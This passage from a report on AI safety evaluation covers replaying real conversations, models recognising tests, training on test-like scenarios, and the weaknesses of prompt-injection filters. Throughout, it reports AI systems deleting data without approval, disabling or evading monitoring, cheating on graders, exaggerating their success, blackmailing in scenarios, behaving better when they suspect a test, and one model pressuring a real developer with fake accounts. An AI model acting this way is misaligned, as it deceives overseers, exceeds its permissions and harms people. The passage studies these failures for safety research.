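OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, instead of with a real rate, so any bias the two simulations share cancels. This would have improved the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. Simulated harassment fell 3 percent, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The same correction would have worsened the sexual content forecast, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

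On this basis, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30 percent fewer false claims of finished work. The company tested many categories at a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests. If nothing had changed, about two out of 20 such tests would still look significant.

In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the new emphasis on real conversations and argued that it matters little if someone can trick a model into making hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice.

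OpenAI does report a check against real use for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, the company monitored their use and found increases of similar size. The card gives no figures for this comparison, which covers only use inside the company.

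OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast that Astra would seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to about 70 percent, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent despite the lower total.

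The simulated coding tasks had also become easier to recognise. A judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than the reasoning in the original sessions. The reduction was slightly larger, 57 percent, when OpenAI left out every task on which either model expressed a suspicion that it was being tested. That is reassuring, although the models may have had suspicions they did not write down.

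### What replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from business accounts or the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The coding sessions came from OpenAI staff. A forecast that is accurate for ordinary ChatGPT users could therefore be wrong for a hospital or a bank that uses the same model.

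The automated graders are a less obvious weakness. The same graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate, so a forecast can look accurate when both are wrong. Suppose a failure occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies but only once in 100,000 simulated replies, so the simulated rate is too low by a factor of 5. If the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 in both sets, the forecast is 11 and the observed rate is 15, and the forecast seems too low by a factor of only 1.4. Five of the 20 observed rates for GPT-5.4 are below 10 per 100,000, so even a very low rate of false alarms could distort them. Checking a sample of the flagged replies by hand would reveal the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find, especially deception that a grader can recognise only from the chain of thought. If future models reason less openly, the graders may miss more failures.

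Replay also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model can run a company's accounts and the old one couldn't, people will send it requests that appear in no past conversation. The models in the study were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how the method would perform after a sudden jump in capability.

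Finally, OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, much as Angell and colleagues do with replies. This would not reveal failures that arise only in new kinds of use.

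## When safety tests stop representing use

Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations partly because models can recognise many prepared safety tests. A model that behaves well mainly when it suspects a test will appear safer in testing than it is in use. Scores can also overstate safety when the model's training data resemble the test or come from the same source.

### How easily a model recognises a test

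Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and standard tests. They gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for reasoning about the oversight process, which they call metagaming.

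| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
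| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Results were similar for two private OpenAI tests, where the classifier labeled 98.9 and 99.5 percent of transcripts as tests. The classifier mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

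The first column measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked. It doesn't show that the model noticed the test while working on it. The second column counts only cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test, so it may miss many others.

In the worst case, a model that recognises tests would appear far safer in testing than it is in use. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise fails once in 1,000 replies. If it recognises 99 percent of test prompts, its failure rate in the test is 1 in 100,000, and a test of 10,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of showing no failures. If it mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 95 in 100,000, which is 95 times the rate in the test.

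### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A developer therefore can't use a recognition rate of 99 percent to correct a safety score.

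Experiments disagree on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of several open models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned a test tended to behave more safely, and that this awareness raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. In another experiment, training models on documents about how evaluations are designed improved their safety scores. The models' reasoning never mentioned a test, so counting such mentions would have missed the effect.

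Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity during a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this kind of adjustment to make it behave as it did with real users. This is a promising way to get scores that better reflect real use, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model.

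Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

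On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression was that the two models lied and exaggerated their success about equally often. If so, much of the threefold improvement on the benchmark would not appear in use. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a few days' work. A model may also respond differently to an explicit announcement than to its own suspicion.

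In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs that the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have shaped a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

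Suppose an audit of 1,000 test transcripts finds 20 failures, a rate of 2 percent. All 20 are among the 570 transcripts in which the model's awareness of being tested did not affect its choices. If the other 430 would have failed equally often without that awareness, the rate should have been about 3.5 percent. A test could also overstate the failure rate, if a model takes risks because it believes that nobody real can be hurt.

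Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks of interest arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

### Training on cases like the test

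A safety score can also improve because the developer has trained the model on similar cases. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report results on (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They started with fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of runs. The researchers wrote thousands of new scenarios with the same structure and trained copies of the model on good responses to them.

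| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the wrong action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also explain the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios and responses of the second kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

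Training on scenarios similar to those in this test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, but a developer who looked only at the test might conclude that the training had removed more than nine tenths of the problem. The training had made the test in-distribution, so the score no longer measured how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

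The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods.

The advice data in the bottom row worked better, even though it looks quite different from the test. In those conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Matching the drop in misalignment rate from this data took 28 times as much test-like data, and the model trained on the advice data had the best overall result on the separate audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of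 1 percent.

In one experiment, training on documents about those principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents survived later training in experiments with a smaller model.

The separate audit is still a test, and Kutasov and colleagues did not compare it with failure rates in real use. Their experiments therefore show that a gain on one safety test may not carry over to another, and carrying over to deployment is a stronger requirement. A developer can at least keep some tests unlike anything in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues also chose models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that it could not have been in their pretraining data.

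### Filters that learn where a prompt came from

Many developers add a filter to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent is reading. They usually train and test the filter on a mixture of public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how such filters perform on a dataset that was not in the mixture.

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47 percent of them malicious. His main filter was a linear classifier applied to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processes a prompt. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the filter's AUC was 0.997. Fomin then retrained the filter on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the other one, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912. An AUC of 0.997 means that in 1,000 random pairs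 of a malicious and a harmless prompt, the filter would rate the harmless one as more likely to be malicious in about 3 pairs. With an AUC of 0.912, it would do so in about 88.

On the six datasets with an official test set, the filter's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when its training had not included the dataset being tested. Similar filters built on three other language models also did worse on datasets left out of their training.

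As with the chest X-rays, the source of an example was a strong clue to its label. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a filter could do well by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets were only part of the problem.

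To find the shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight that the filter gives each pattern in the model's activity with and without each dataset:

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets).

If a pattern's weight falls from 0.8 with all the datasets to 0.1 without one of them, its retention is at most 0.125, so its usefulness depends heavily on that dataset. A pattern with a retention near 1 is more likely to reflect something that attacks have in common. In the models Fomin examined this way, 28 to 44 percent of the most influential patterns were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

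A developer can run the same check on existing datasets without labelling anything new. The result still doesn't forecast performance in deployment, because the dataset left out is also public, and users' prompts may differ from those in all the public datasets.

### Users who adapt after release

People also change their requests once they have tried a model. Chan notes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that users often find prompts that evaluators never tested, and that people got around GPT-4's safety training shortly after its release. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who defeated twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The Gaussian theorem behind accuracy-on-the-line excludes shifts like these, which people choose using what they know about the model.

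Suppose that a service receives 10,000 hostile requests a day and the model fails on 1 percent of them, or 100 a day. If all hostile users then switch to a wording that works half the time, there will be 5,000 failures a day, even though the model and the number of hostile requests haven't changed. A forecast that was right before the wording spread would now be too low by a factor of 50.

Williams and colleagues point out that ordinary use also changes, for example because of world events or new connections to other software. A developer therefore has to keep measuring failure rates after release.

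### What outside evaluators make of the scores

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have severe misalignment that it had not found. The argument relied partly on Anthropic's own alignment tests and partly on its experience with earlier models and training methods. The report listed as a limitation that the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

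METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the conclusion depends little on good alignment scores and will become less secure as models become more capable.

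The review was fairly brief, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

METR had raised the same concern about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its February *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment assessment could detect problems, since the model might recognise the tests. In a March version, METR agreed that the risk was very low but recommended a deeper investigation of test awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another response, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

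An older proposal from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, would test the developers' understanding as well as the model. Chan suggests prediction evaluations, which a regulator could run as follows:

1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a description of the new tests but cannot run them, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each one.
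4. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

A developer whose yes-or-no predictions were right only about half the time would have shown little understanding of how its test results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

High accuracy would be harder to interpret. If a model behaves safely in 95 of 100 new tests, a developer who predicts "safe" every time will be right 95 percent of the time without understanding the model. Replay had a similar problem when it did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It would help to compare the developer's predictions, as Chan suggests, with those of a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it.

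Chan also raises some objections to the proposal. Running a wider range of tests might be simpler than asking anyone to predict their results. Developers will have a reason to exaggerate a danger if a regulator punishes them more for underestimating it than for overestimating it. And if the model recognises both sets of tests, the developer could predict the second set perfectly and still be wrong about behaviour in use. The forecasts OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4 avoid this last problem because real conversations replaced the second set of tests.

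### Why a stress test need not estimate a frequency

Many safety tests have a purpose besides forecasting. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

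Nine failures in 43 runs put the failure rate for this exercise between about 10 and 36 percent. This range does not predict the rate in ordinary use, where few people ask for such a task and the safeguards are normally on. But a single failure shows that the model is capable of this behaviour, and the people responsible can act without knowing how common it is. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

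The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so a developer might dismiss the failures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in a simulation and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

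Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

Developers still need to know how often each failure occurs to decide which to fix first, and for common failures they can measure this in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. These sessions are not a random sample of all coding work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

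OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining fixed tests, deployment simulation, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. These methods suit failures of different rarity. A random sample of 300 sessions will almost certainly contain a failure that occurs in 2 percent of sessions, while a stress test that recreates the right conditions might find a far rarer one in a few dozen runs.
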